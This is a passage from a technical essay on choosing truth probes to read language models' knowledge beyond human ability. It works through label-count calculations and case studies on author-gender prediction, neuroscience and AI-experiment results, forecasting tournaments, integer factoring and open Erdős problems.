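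Step 4 can need more labels than the choice between candidates. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, but even 1,000 is several times the 231 needed to choose between two candidates at a gap of 0.4. Fitting a probe makes sense when a program can generate and label the questions for almost nothing. When labels are expensive, the researcher may do better to keep the types that pass step 2 and accept missing some of what the model knows.

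The researcher can add the fitted probe to the list of candidates, but has to compare it with the others on the second pool, whose labels were not used to fit any of them. With thousands of weights, the probe can match its training labels regardless of what it tracks, so it would automatically beat every other candidate on the training questions.

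## Prediction questions on which models beat people

Language models have done better than people on several kinds of question. The answers come from a record or a later event, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. Correcting the model and human accuracies for guessing gives k and h. The label counts in this section are for two candidates and a 1% chance of a wrong choice.

### Guessing an author's gender

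The task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) was to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. The posts come from a 2006 academic collection in which bloggers reported their own gender. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while pretrained Llama models reached about 80%. That makes k 0.6 and h 0.2, a gap of 0.4, so 231 labels are enough.

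The models reached 80% whether or not they had labels to learn from. With correct labels, accuracy was 80.5%. With a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses no labels, it was 79.7%. CCS looks for a direction in the activations, but ICM looks for a set of labels that makes sense to the model as a whole. It gives each set D a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

To compute P, the method takes each example in turn, shows the model all the others with their current labels, and measures the probability the model gives to the example's own current label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If the labels follow a concept that the model has, such as "written by a man", each label is easy to infer from the others. The term I counts contradictions, such as "A is the man's post" and "B is the man's post" for the same pair, and α sets the balance between P and I.

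The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. To avoid getting stuck on a poor set of labels, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the model.

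ICM can work only if the concept is already prominent in the model. When the researchers tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which no model could predict, it did no better than chance. Its success on author gender therefore suggests that the models had already learned how men's and women's writing differs. The annotators' labels had low accuracy but contained no contradictions, so a consistency check couldn't have distinguished them from the model's.

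The human figure is less certain than the model's. It comes from 100 pairs and could be off by about ten percentage points, so the number of labels could be anywhere from about 100 to 900. The same annotators scored 53.8% on another 48 pairs. Nothing suggests that they were specialists in identifying authors. A specialist would probably use a program that counts words, so the simulated expert may be harder to beat than these five people.

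Llama may also have seen the answers in training. The posts have been public for two decades, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the training data included them because Meta has not released it. If a model had memorized a post together with its author's profile, it could recall the gender stated there instead of inferring it from the post. A researcher could avoid this by collecting a few hundred new pairs of posts written after the model's training ended by bloggers who state their gender.

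### Results of neuroscience experiments

Using newly published results helps ensure that a model hasn't already seen the answers. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The task is to pick the original.

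Of the 202 participants, 171 passed the checks on expertise and attention. Most of those who passed were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. The 171 averaged 63.4%, and the fifth who rated their own expertise highest on each item averaged 66.2%. The language models averaged 81.4%, and every model beat the experts, including those with only 7 billion parameters.

The models did not answer a question in words. Luo and colleagues computed the perplexity of each version, a measure of how much the text surprises the model, and counted the less surprising version as its choice:

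PPL(X) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the model gave each token based on the earlier ones, and t is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

Several checks suggest that the models had not memorized the abstracts. They did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints, than on later ones. The researchers also compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, and found signs of memorization for the Gettysburg Address but not for BrainBench. This check is weak on its own, because it also found no such signs for scientific articles known to be in one model's training data. In the strongest check, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on the neuroscience literature, without preprints or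 the test items, and it still beat the experts.

Different items were difficult for the models and for the experts. The correlation between an average model's difficulty ranking and the experts' was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. The overlap is at least 0.36 and probably larger. If the models' knowledge and the experts' were unrelated, it would be 0.628 × 0.732, or about 0.46, which is 92 of the 200 questions.

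BrainBench is no longer a reliable test of prediction, because current models may have been trained on the 2023 abstracts and the articles that cite them. Another 100 items written by GPT-4 gave similar results, so making a new set from recent abstracts need not take much expert time. The label on such an item records what the study reported, which may not be how the brain works. Each statement should therefore say "the study found", because otherwise the label will be wrong if the result fails to replicate.

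Models have a much smaller lead in a more recent test. On *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, models scored between 14% and 26% and experts about 20%. The number of labels needed depends only on the difference between the two accuracies, and would be about 2,600 even with the best model. The experts were good at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. A researcher could use such ratings to find questions that experts can't answer, and then test whether the model does better on them.

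### Results of AI experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two research ideas would work better, for example which of two methods for getting past a model's safety training would succeed more often. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper. They are compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the one that did better on most of them. The full test set has 1,585 pairs. For 45 pairs about language processing, they recruited 25 specialists, five for each of five topics.

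Each specialist spent about nine minutes on a pair, and the majority vote of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with summaries of relevant older papers in its prompt, was right on 29 (64.4%). The model led by seven questions, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. It scored 77% on the full set, which no specialists took. If people would do no better than chance on that set too, the gap would be 0.54 and 127 labels would be enough.

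Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the end of the model's training data, and the search for related papers stopped at the same date. The system also scored 63.6% on comparisons among 35 ideas with unpublished results. The researchers showed each pair to the model in both orders and counted any answer that changed with the order as wrong, which is stricter than ordinary accuracy and may understate k.

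Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, even with the retrieved papers, and other frontier models of the time did little better. The result doesn't show whether training brought out knowledge the model already had or taught it a new skill, so the researcher would have to look for candidates in the fine-tuned model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task, with labels from public leaderboards. Smaller models could help because outsiders are more likely to have access to their activations.

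The human baseline affects the number of labels more than the subject does:

| Questions | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy | k − h | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author gender | 80% | 60% (five annotators) | 0.40 | 231 |
| Neuroscience results | 81.4% | 63.4% (all 171 experts) | 0.36 | 285 |
| Neuroscience results | 81.4% | 66.2% (most expert fifth on each item) | 0.30 | 399 |
| AI experiments | 64.4% | 48.9% (majority of five specialists) | 0.31 | 381 |
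| AI experiments | 64.4% | 60.0% (best specialist on each topic) | 0.09 | 4,663 |

The last row is too pessimistic. Wen, Si and colleagues chose the best specialists by their scores on the same 45 pairs, with as few as six pairs per topic, so some of them probably scored well by luck. The range from 381 to 4,663 shows that 45 questions are too few to measure the size of the gap precisely.

### Forecasting tournaments

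Nobody can leak the answer to a question about the future, but models have only recently caught up with the best human forecasters on such questions.

Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast events, compares AI systems with its strongest human forecasters, called Pros. In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus put 99 questions to ten Pros and to the ten best of 173 bots, and combined the forecasts of each group. The organizers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The bots' average score relative to the Pros was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier it had been about −20. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten beat every individual bot. The estimated average gap slightly favors the Pros, and if that estimate is right, no number of labels would show that the bots are better.

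The other main comparison is ForecastBench, in which the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Half the questions come from public data series and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions, but its overall accuracy was not significantly different from theirs (p = 0.41).

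The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

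On September 5, 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, there were hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the cup covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A ranking also isn't enough to calculate k and h, which require the accuracy of both models and people on the same questions.

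A further problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and that price summarizes what people believe. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 527 sets of forecasts, finds that 442 were significantly worse than repeating that price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

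When ForecastBench ran its own basic models without the market price, their median score was 51.5, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they reached 68.1, while simply copying the price scores 70.9. These runs include older models, and stronger ones may predict better. When choosing a probe, the researcher should leave the price out of the prompt, because the simulated human can copy it too, and use it as the human baseline instead.

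### Why forecasts make noisy labels

A forecaster who knows everything that can be known about an event can still be wrong. If the true chance of rain is 70%, "It will rain" is the best answer, but it will be wrong on three days out of ten. Under the earlier correction for wrong labels, this 30% error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 0.6)², or 6.25, from 231 to about 1,440.

Forecasters also often agree on which outcome is more likely and differ only on the probability. Suppose that the true chance is 70%, the model's belief says 70% and the simulated human says 60%. Both would answer "Yes" every time, so counting right answers can never separate them. The Brier score can. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and lower is better:

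- If the event happens, the belief scores 0.09 and the simulated human 0.16.
- If it doesn't happen, the belief scores 0.49 and the simulated human 0.36.

The belief leads by 0.07 in the first case and trails by 0.13 in the second, so its average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01. The lead has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions, so by a normal approximation, reducing the chance of a wrong choice to 1% takes around 455 questions. On the market questions, Dominus puts Cassi's lead over the superforecasters at 0.0047. With the same variation, confirming a lead of that size would take about 2,000 questions.

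A researcher can reduce the noise by asking about events that one side considers nearly certain and the other does not. Such disagreements are rare in markets, where about half of ForecastBench's questions already have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

### How leaked answers inflate tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so many developers test their systems on events that have already happened and try to hide the outcomes. The outcomes can still leak if the model read about the event in training, and telling it to forget doesn't help. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a finding that models asked to pretend not to know an outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know it. Outcomes can also leak through a search engine, which may misdate a page or return an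 article updated after the event.

A model can appear to beat people because the outcomes of a few questions leaked to it. AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Seeing the outcome of a typical question would lower a system's expected score on it from about 0.11 to near zero, so leaks on 3% of the questions would produce a lead of this size. The developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. The share of questions affected could be different, because the leaked results may be concentrated on a few questions or spread across many.

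A leak also makes a question useless as a probe. If the model has read that someone won an election, it knows the answer, but so does everyone else who read the news, so the simulated human would get the question right too. People who forecast before the election would still score poorly, so the measured gap would look large even though the question couldn't distinguish the model from the simulated human.

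### A case outside language models

The gap can be much larger for networks that learn from measurements instead of human writing. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not known that such photographs contained this information. If specialists could only guess, the gap on pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, would be 0.94, and 42 labels would be enough. Patients' records would provide the correct answers.

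Predicting a patient's sex from these photographs comes close to the strictest meaning of "people cannot", because nobody had written down how to do it. The network learned the connection from photographs and recorded sexes. But it has never learned to predict what people say, so there is no reason to expect it to contain a simulated human. It also outputs only the patient's sex and has no statement to judge as true or false.

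To choose a truth probe with this knowledge, a researcher would need a model that takes both images and text, and would pair each photograph with a statement such as "This is a woman's eye." A general-purpose model may not have learned to tell women's eyes from men's. Fine-tuning could teach it, but the model would then learn the answers from labels its developers supply, and the researcher would have to check whether it represents those answers as true or only as the expected reply.

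### Whether a truth probe could read the answer

The studies of language models raise the same question, because a model can predict well without judging a statement. The author-gender task comes closest to what a probe needs, because "A man wrote post A" is an ordinary statement, the model is open, and the method works without written reasoning. The knowledge is also plausibly in the activations, since knowing who is writing helps predict the next word.

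The model could still represent "this sounds like a man" without connecting it to the truth of a statement about the author. ICM gets its results with many labeled examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning, and a probe on a single unprompted statement might find less. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS on three other tasks, including common misconceptions, where ICM reached 90.9% and CCS 63.0%. They did not report CCS results on author gender, so it is unclear whether a search of the activations would find this knowledge without labels.

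BrainBench's test is further from judging whether a statement is true. Perplexity adds up small surprises over a whole abstract, and the model never has to represent the abstract as false. The researcher could give the model the background and methods, add "The study found that activity increased", and measure the margin between "True" and "False". This might lower k. The conversational versions of the models did worse on BrainBench than the base models, and Luo and colleagues warn that prompted judgments may be less reliable than probabilities.

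The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gives a direct verdict on each pair of ideas, but OpenAI has not released its weights, so an outside researcher can't read its activations. Forecasting systems are the hardest to use. The best ones combine several models with searches and long written arguments, so much of the information they use is on pages that a person could also read. A probe applied to one of the models before any searches or written arguments would draw on forecasting ability closer to that of ForecastBench's basic models, which score 51.5 when they aren't given the price.

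### The objection that models only use statistical cues

A skeptic might say that none of these models knows the answer. The model that identifies a blogger's gender has learned which words men use more often, and the model that predicts an experiment's result has learned which results tend to follow which methods. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) supports this view. Models it trained on scientific text with the order reversed did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't depend on the structure of human language.

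The choice of candidate should depend on where the cue comes from, whether or not this counts as knowledge. Word choice is evidence about who wrote a post, and it would work equally well on a new blog, so a candidate that combines such evidence better than people do is ahead for the right reason. But if the altered BrainBench abstracts read slightly less naturally because somebody edited them, a model could pick the originals without any idea of how brains work. The researcher might then choose a direction that represents "this text sounds natural" as the truth probe.

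Luo and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences with the altered result, so awkward wording within those sentences can't explain most of the success. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with others from the same subfield. But an edited result may still fit badly with the aims stated at the start of the abstract, since scientists tend to report findings that support the idea they set out to test. A safer design would have the same writer or program rewrite both versions.

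Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether their system relied on cues by splitting the questions according to whether a suspected cue pointed to the right answer. Since a paper usually favors its own new method over older ones, a model could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won. It had a slight bias towards longer descriptions, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference. When the more mathematical idea had lost, that cue often misled the specialists but not the system.

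Pairs of that last kind are especially useful for choosing a probe. For example, if people were right on only 30% of blog posts whose topic suggests the wrong gender and the model were right on 65%, the effective gap would be 0.7 and the number of labels required would fall from 231 to 76. These accuracies are invented, and the topic may mislead the model too, so the researcher would have to measure both accuracies on new posts.

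If the model relies on cues, it may not be certain of any answer. An accuracy of 80% could mean that it is certain of 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, or that it is 80% sure of every one. The formula gives about the same number of labels in both cases, because it uses only the accuracies. But the estimate of the overlap is meaningless in the second case, because there is no separate group of deciding questions to count. Burns's test without labels would also struggle, because it relies on the model's probabilities being near 0 or 1, and a well-calibrated probability here would be 0.8. A person who trusted a stereotype could easily be more confident than that.

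## Factoring, arithmetic and open mathematical problems

Forecasting questions have noisy labels, and the researcher has to wait for the outcomes. Factoring questions avoid both problems, because a program can build them from the answer. For example, it can multiply two random primes, 1,423 and 3,907, to get 5,559,661, and label the statement "the smaller prime factor of 5,559,661 ends in 1 or 3" as true. Longer primes make the question harder, so the researcher needs a length at which the model can still answer but people can't.

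### Where people, models and programs stop

A person without a computer can divide the product by each prime in turn. There are 168 primes below 1,000, so a six-digit product takes at most 168 divisions, or just under an hour at 20 seconds each. An eight-digit product takes up to 1,229 divisions and seven hours, and a ten-digit product up to 9,592 divisions and 53 hours.

A product of two primes is much easier to factor when the primes are close together, because Pierre de Fermat's method then works quickly. For example, 8,051 is 49 less than 90², so it equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The researcher should therefore choose primes that are far apart, for instance by making the larger at least twice the smaller.

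Programs can factor much larger numbers. In *RSA_numbers*, Stamm-Wilbrandt used a desktop processor to factor a 59-digit product in one second, a 79-digit product in 70 seconds and a 100-digit product in about an hour and a half. The record is RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored in September 2026. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that he has not explained his method. He can't have tried primes at random, as the article suggests, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. The previous record, a 250-digit number factored in 2020, took 2,700 years of processor time, according to SciTechDaily, and one of the people who worked on it expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much.

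The closest evidence on neural networks comes from one trained only to factor. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) reports high accuracy for factors of up to 20 bits (about a million). The test products were new to the network, although it had seen their prime factors in other products. Each extra bit in the factors roughly doubled the training data and compute needed, so ten more bits would require about a thousand times as much if that trend continued. At 68 bits, the network learned the rough size of the factors, but its accuracy on the finer digits was close to chance.

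A language model gets little training of this kind, so its limit is probably lower when it must answer in one forward pass. With written reasoning, it can work through a method step by step. Pollard's rho, a standard method, finds a prime factor p after roughly √p steps. That is a few hundred steps for a ten-digit product and about 100,000 for a 20-digit one, and each step requires multiplying and dividing long numbers. Faster methods take fewer steps, so the estimate for written reasoning in this table is rough.

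| Who is factoring | Longest product | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A person with pencil and paper | About 8 digits in a working day | Calculated at 20 seconds a division |
| A language model in one forward pass | Has to be measured | |
| A language model with written reasoning and no code | Probably a few tens of digits at most | Calculated from the number of steps |
| A desktop program | 100 digits in about an hour and a half | Measured |
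| The record computation | 260 digits | Measured |

Even if someone has published a language model's accuracy by number of digits, the researcher needs the figures for the particular model and reading point, which take little effort to measure.

### Measuring the two curves

For each even length from 4 to 24 digits, a program generates 400 new products and writes one statement about each. For the first accuracy curve, the researcher asks the model for an immediate verdict and scores the margin between "True" and "False". For the second, the model may reason in writing up to a fixed length but can't run code. Both curves should fall towards 50% as the numbers get longer, and the second should fall later. With 400 questions at each length, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above 55% is unlikely to be luck.

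A probe that reads the statement before any reasoning needs questions of lengths where the first curve is high. People then have to attempt questions of the same lengths with paper and a time limit. Suppose the model scored 80% on six-digit products and people with one minute each scored 50%. The gap would be 0.6, and 103 questions would be enough to choose between two candidates with a 1% chance of error. But the first curve might already be near 50% at four digits, a length that people can manage in a few minutes. Factoring would then provide no deciding questions for this reading point.

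The question must also be worded so that candidates can't answer it from the size of the number. In *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization* (2023), a network accurately predicted one bit of each factor, which the paper says is possible from the size of the product alone. Decimal digits have the same problem, since two four-digit primes whose product is above 90 million must both begin with 9. There may also be a less obvious cue. *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer* (2023) describes a classifier that correctly answered a yes/no question about the ratio of the two primes 72% of the time, although its author had expected chance accuracy. The author can't explain the result and asks others to replicate it.

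A batch of 617-digit products is a simple test for such leaks. Common encryption keys are this long, and Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking one would take roughly ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. Every candidate should therefore score 50% on that batch, and a higher score would mean that the wording reveals something about the answers.

A desktop program takes a second or less to factor numbers of any length a language model is likely to manage. People therefore can't answer these questions unaided, but they can with a computer. Making the numbers longer doesn't help, because the model fails at much shorter lengths than the programs do. Until September 2026, for example, nobody could say whether the smaller factor of RSA-260 ended in 1 or 3 (it ends in 1). But a model trained before then presumably couldn't either, so the model's belief and the simulated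 human's answer would both have been guesses. A model that could answer such questions about 617-digit numbers could break widely used encryption.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Multiplication has the same limitation, though people can handle larger numbers by hand than they can when factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers on paper takes n² single-digit products, so two four-digit numbers take 16 and two ten-digit numbers take 100. Most people could do this with patience, so these questions mainly expose a simulated human who answers off the top of their head. Someone with a computer can multiply numbers with thousands of digits almost instantly.

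The researcher should ask about the middle digits of a product, since the first and last digits are easy to find. For 4,817 × 6,359, rounding gives about 31 million, and the last digit is 3 because 7 × 9 = 63. The thousands digit depends on four single-digit products and the carry from the columns to the right. The full product is 30,631,303, so the statement "the thousands digit of 4,817 × 6,359 is odd" is true.

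Logic puzzles are harder to label. Suppose A, B and C each either always lie or always tell the truth. A says that B is a liar, and B says that A and C are the same kind. If A is honest, B is lying, so C differs from A and is a liar. If A is a liar, B is honest, so C is the same as A and is a liar. C is therefore a liar in both cases, but A could be either kind. A researcher who built the puzzle from a solution in which A is honest might label "A is honest" as true, although it doesn't follow from the clues.

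To avoid this mistake, the researcher needs to check that every solution gives the same answer. Factoring questions always pass, because a whole number has only one set of prime factors. For most puzzles, checking this requires a program that can solve the puzzle, and anyone with that program can also answer the question. People with computers can therefore usually answer questions based on puzzles of adjustable size.

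The number of people in a puzzle is also a poor measure of difficulty. With 20 people there are about a million combinations of liars and truth-tellers, yet a chain of easy deductions may solve the puzzle in a minute. The number of deductions that must be made in sequence is likely to matter more for a model that answers in one forward pass. The researcher should plot the two accuracy curves against that number instead.

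### Problems that nobody had solved

No one can yet solve an open mathematical problem, even with a computer, but a proof can later provide the label. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures for Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress. They are based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked these problems from 652 that were open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

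To solve one, an AI system has to prove the conjecture or its negation in the proof language Lean. It works alone, without internet access, and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and doesn't redefine its terms or assume the result, so a proof that passes gives a trusted label.

In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but at a cost of $405, so it didn't count. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra under looser limits, and brought the total to five for more than $220,000:

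| Problem | Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | False | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | True | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | True | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | True | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

The two false conjectures are the most useful for choosing a probe, because a simulated mathematician would probably have called both true, while their machine-checked labels are "false". When a conjecture is true, a simulated mathematician who believed it would also be right. Problem 1 concerns sets in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no fixed fraction works. In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that graphs of a certain kind exist, and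 Astra showed that they don't.

Epoch's other set, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has 50 problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. Finding a correct object proves that one exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none does, and the developers estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. In July 2026 they removed two problems because the checking programs might have missed correct solutions. Every label from a set like this would be "yes, one exists", so a candidate that always answered "yes" would score 100%. To prevent this, the researcher would have to reword half of the statements as denials, but a candidate that assumed every object exists would still get them all right.

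Obscure conjectures may be better for a probe than important problems, because they are often easier and a simulated expert is less likely to have an opinion about them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a formal proof search that resolved nine of 353 statements from Erdős's problems, and a separate set of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

*UQ* (2025) collects 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Another language model is instructed to work out its own full or partial solution, compare each answer with it, and reject any answer that is incomplete or wrong. This may be a useful filter, but the model's verdicts can't serve as trusted labels. If the judging model shares a mistake with the model under study, a probe would be scored as correct for repeating it.

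An unanswered question may also be easy for a specialist who never saw it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Questions like these can test a simulated layperson's knowledge but not a simulated specialist's.

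### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. Scientific American reported that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt (cited in The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that such claims should count as unverified until other people can use the model (cited in Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

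About 156 families, or 42% of the results, had a complete Lean proof, and the share was similar in late November. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

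A researcher who needs labels should use only the results with Lean proofs, and only after checking that each formal statement matches the original problem. Nobody had confirmed that the statements matched when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

A probe needs only the verdict, so the written paper matters less than the Lean proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Readers who want to understand the solution have reason to complain about this mismatch, but Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

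In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on November 10, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions are hard to compute. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof had passed checks by three independent programs, but no thorough review by mathematicians was public.

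One question from each of the 156 families would be enough to choose between two candidates if the gap were at least about 0.49. The 722 manuscripts can't be counted separately because those in the same family often depend on one another. Different families may be related too. Seven of Bloom's problems concern the same type of number set, and he notes that a single new idea might settle them all.

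### What a solved problem offers a probe

A model that solves a problem after a long search may not have the answer in its activations when it first reads the problem. Astra's successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours, and half of its attempts on problem 1 failed. OpenAI's results took less work, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. The researcher therefore can't count a solved problem towards k for a probe that reads only the problem statement.

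Solutions are also expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each one costs about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. At that price, 37 labels, which are enough at a gap of 1, would cost $370,000. OpenAI's release has since provided many solutions for free. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them through that release.

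Once a solution is public, people know the answer and later models may learn it in training. The problem stays useful for a model whose training data ends before the solution was published, because the model can imitate only people whose writing it saw. Epoch had not tested any model with training data from after June 2026, and all 17 solutions came later. A researcher should therefore record the date of each solution and use only problems whose solutions were published after the model's training data ends.

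The best-performing models are a poor choice for this work because outsiders can't read their activations. An open model from before October 2026 can be tested on the same problems, but there is less reason to expect it to contain the answers. Even a strong model may fail to recognize a correct result. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about OpenAI's results, called at least one of the prominent ones "a serious hallucination". This is only one anecdote, and the result it dismissed may not be correct.

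Another option is to read the activations after the solution, but a simulated human could then copy the verdict from the text. Asking whether a proof is correct avoids this problem. The researcher takes arguments with Lean proofs that follow them closely, inserts an error such as a wrong sign into half of the arguments, and asks which ones are sound. Even specialists might be unable to judge an argument as difficult as the Yang–Mills proof for some time. The question then tests whether the model can follow a proof, and the label depends on whether the researcher inserted an error. Some changes may be harmless, so someone has to confirm that each altered step is false.

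### Looking for the verdict before the solution

To test whether a model's activations contain the answer to a problem before anyone has settled it, a researcher needs an open-weight model and problems settled after its training ended. A coin toss decides whether the model sees each conjecture or its negation, so a method that always answers "true" should score about 50%. The model reads the statement without reasoning, and a probe fitted on older theorems uses its activations to classify the statement as true or false.

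The probe may have learned to recognize what mathematicians believe, so the researcher also has to score a baseline that calls every conjecture true. If three-quarters of the conjectures turn out to be true, this baseline scores 75% without any knowledge of the solutions. The best evidence comes from false conjectures that experts expected to be true, because a probe that tracks expert opinion would get most of them wrong, while one that tracks the model's own knowledge might get them right.

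A guesser has less than a 1% chance of getting 14 or more of the 17 problems right, but a model is also unlikely to score that high unless it has the correct verdict on nearly all of them. Detecting an accuracy of 65% would take about 110 problems. The results with Lean proofs could supply that many if enough of their formal statements match the original problems.

Testing a system's initial predictions only on problems it later solved can make them look more accurate than they are. A system that predicts that a conjecture is true may spend most of its time trying to prove it, so it is more likely to solve the problem if the prediction was right. Researchers can reduce this bias by using problems that people or an unrelated AI system solved.

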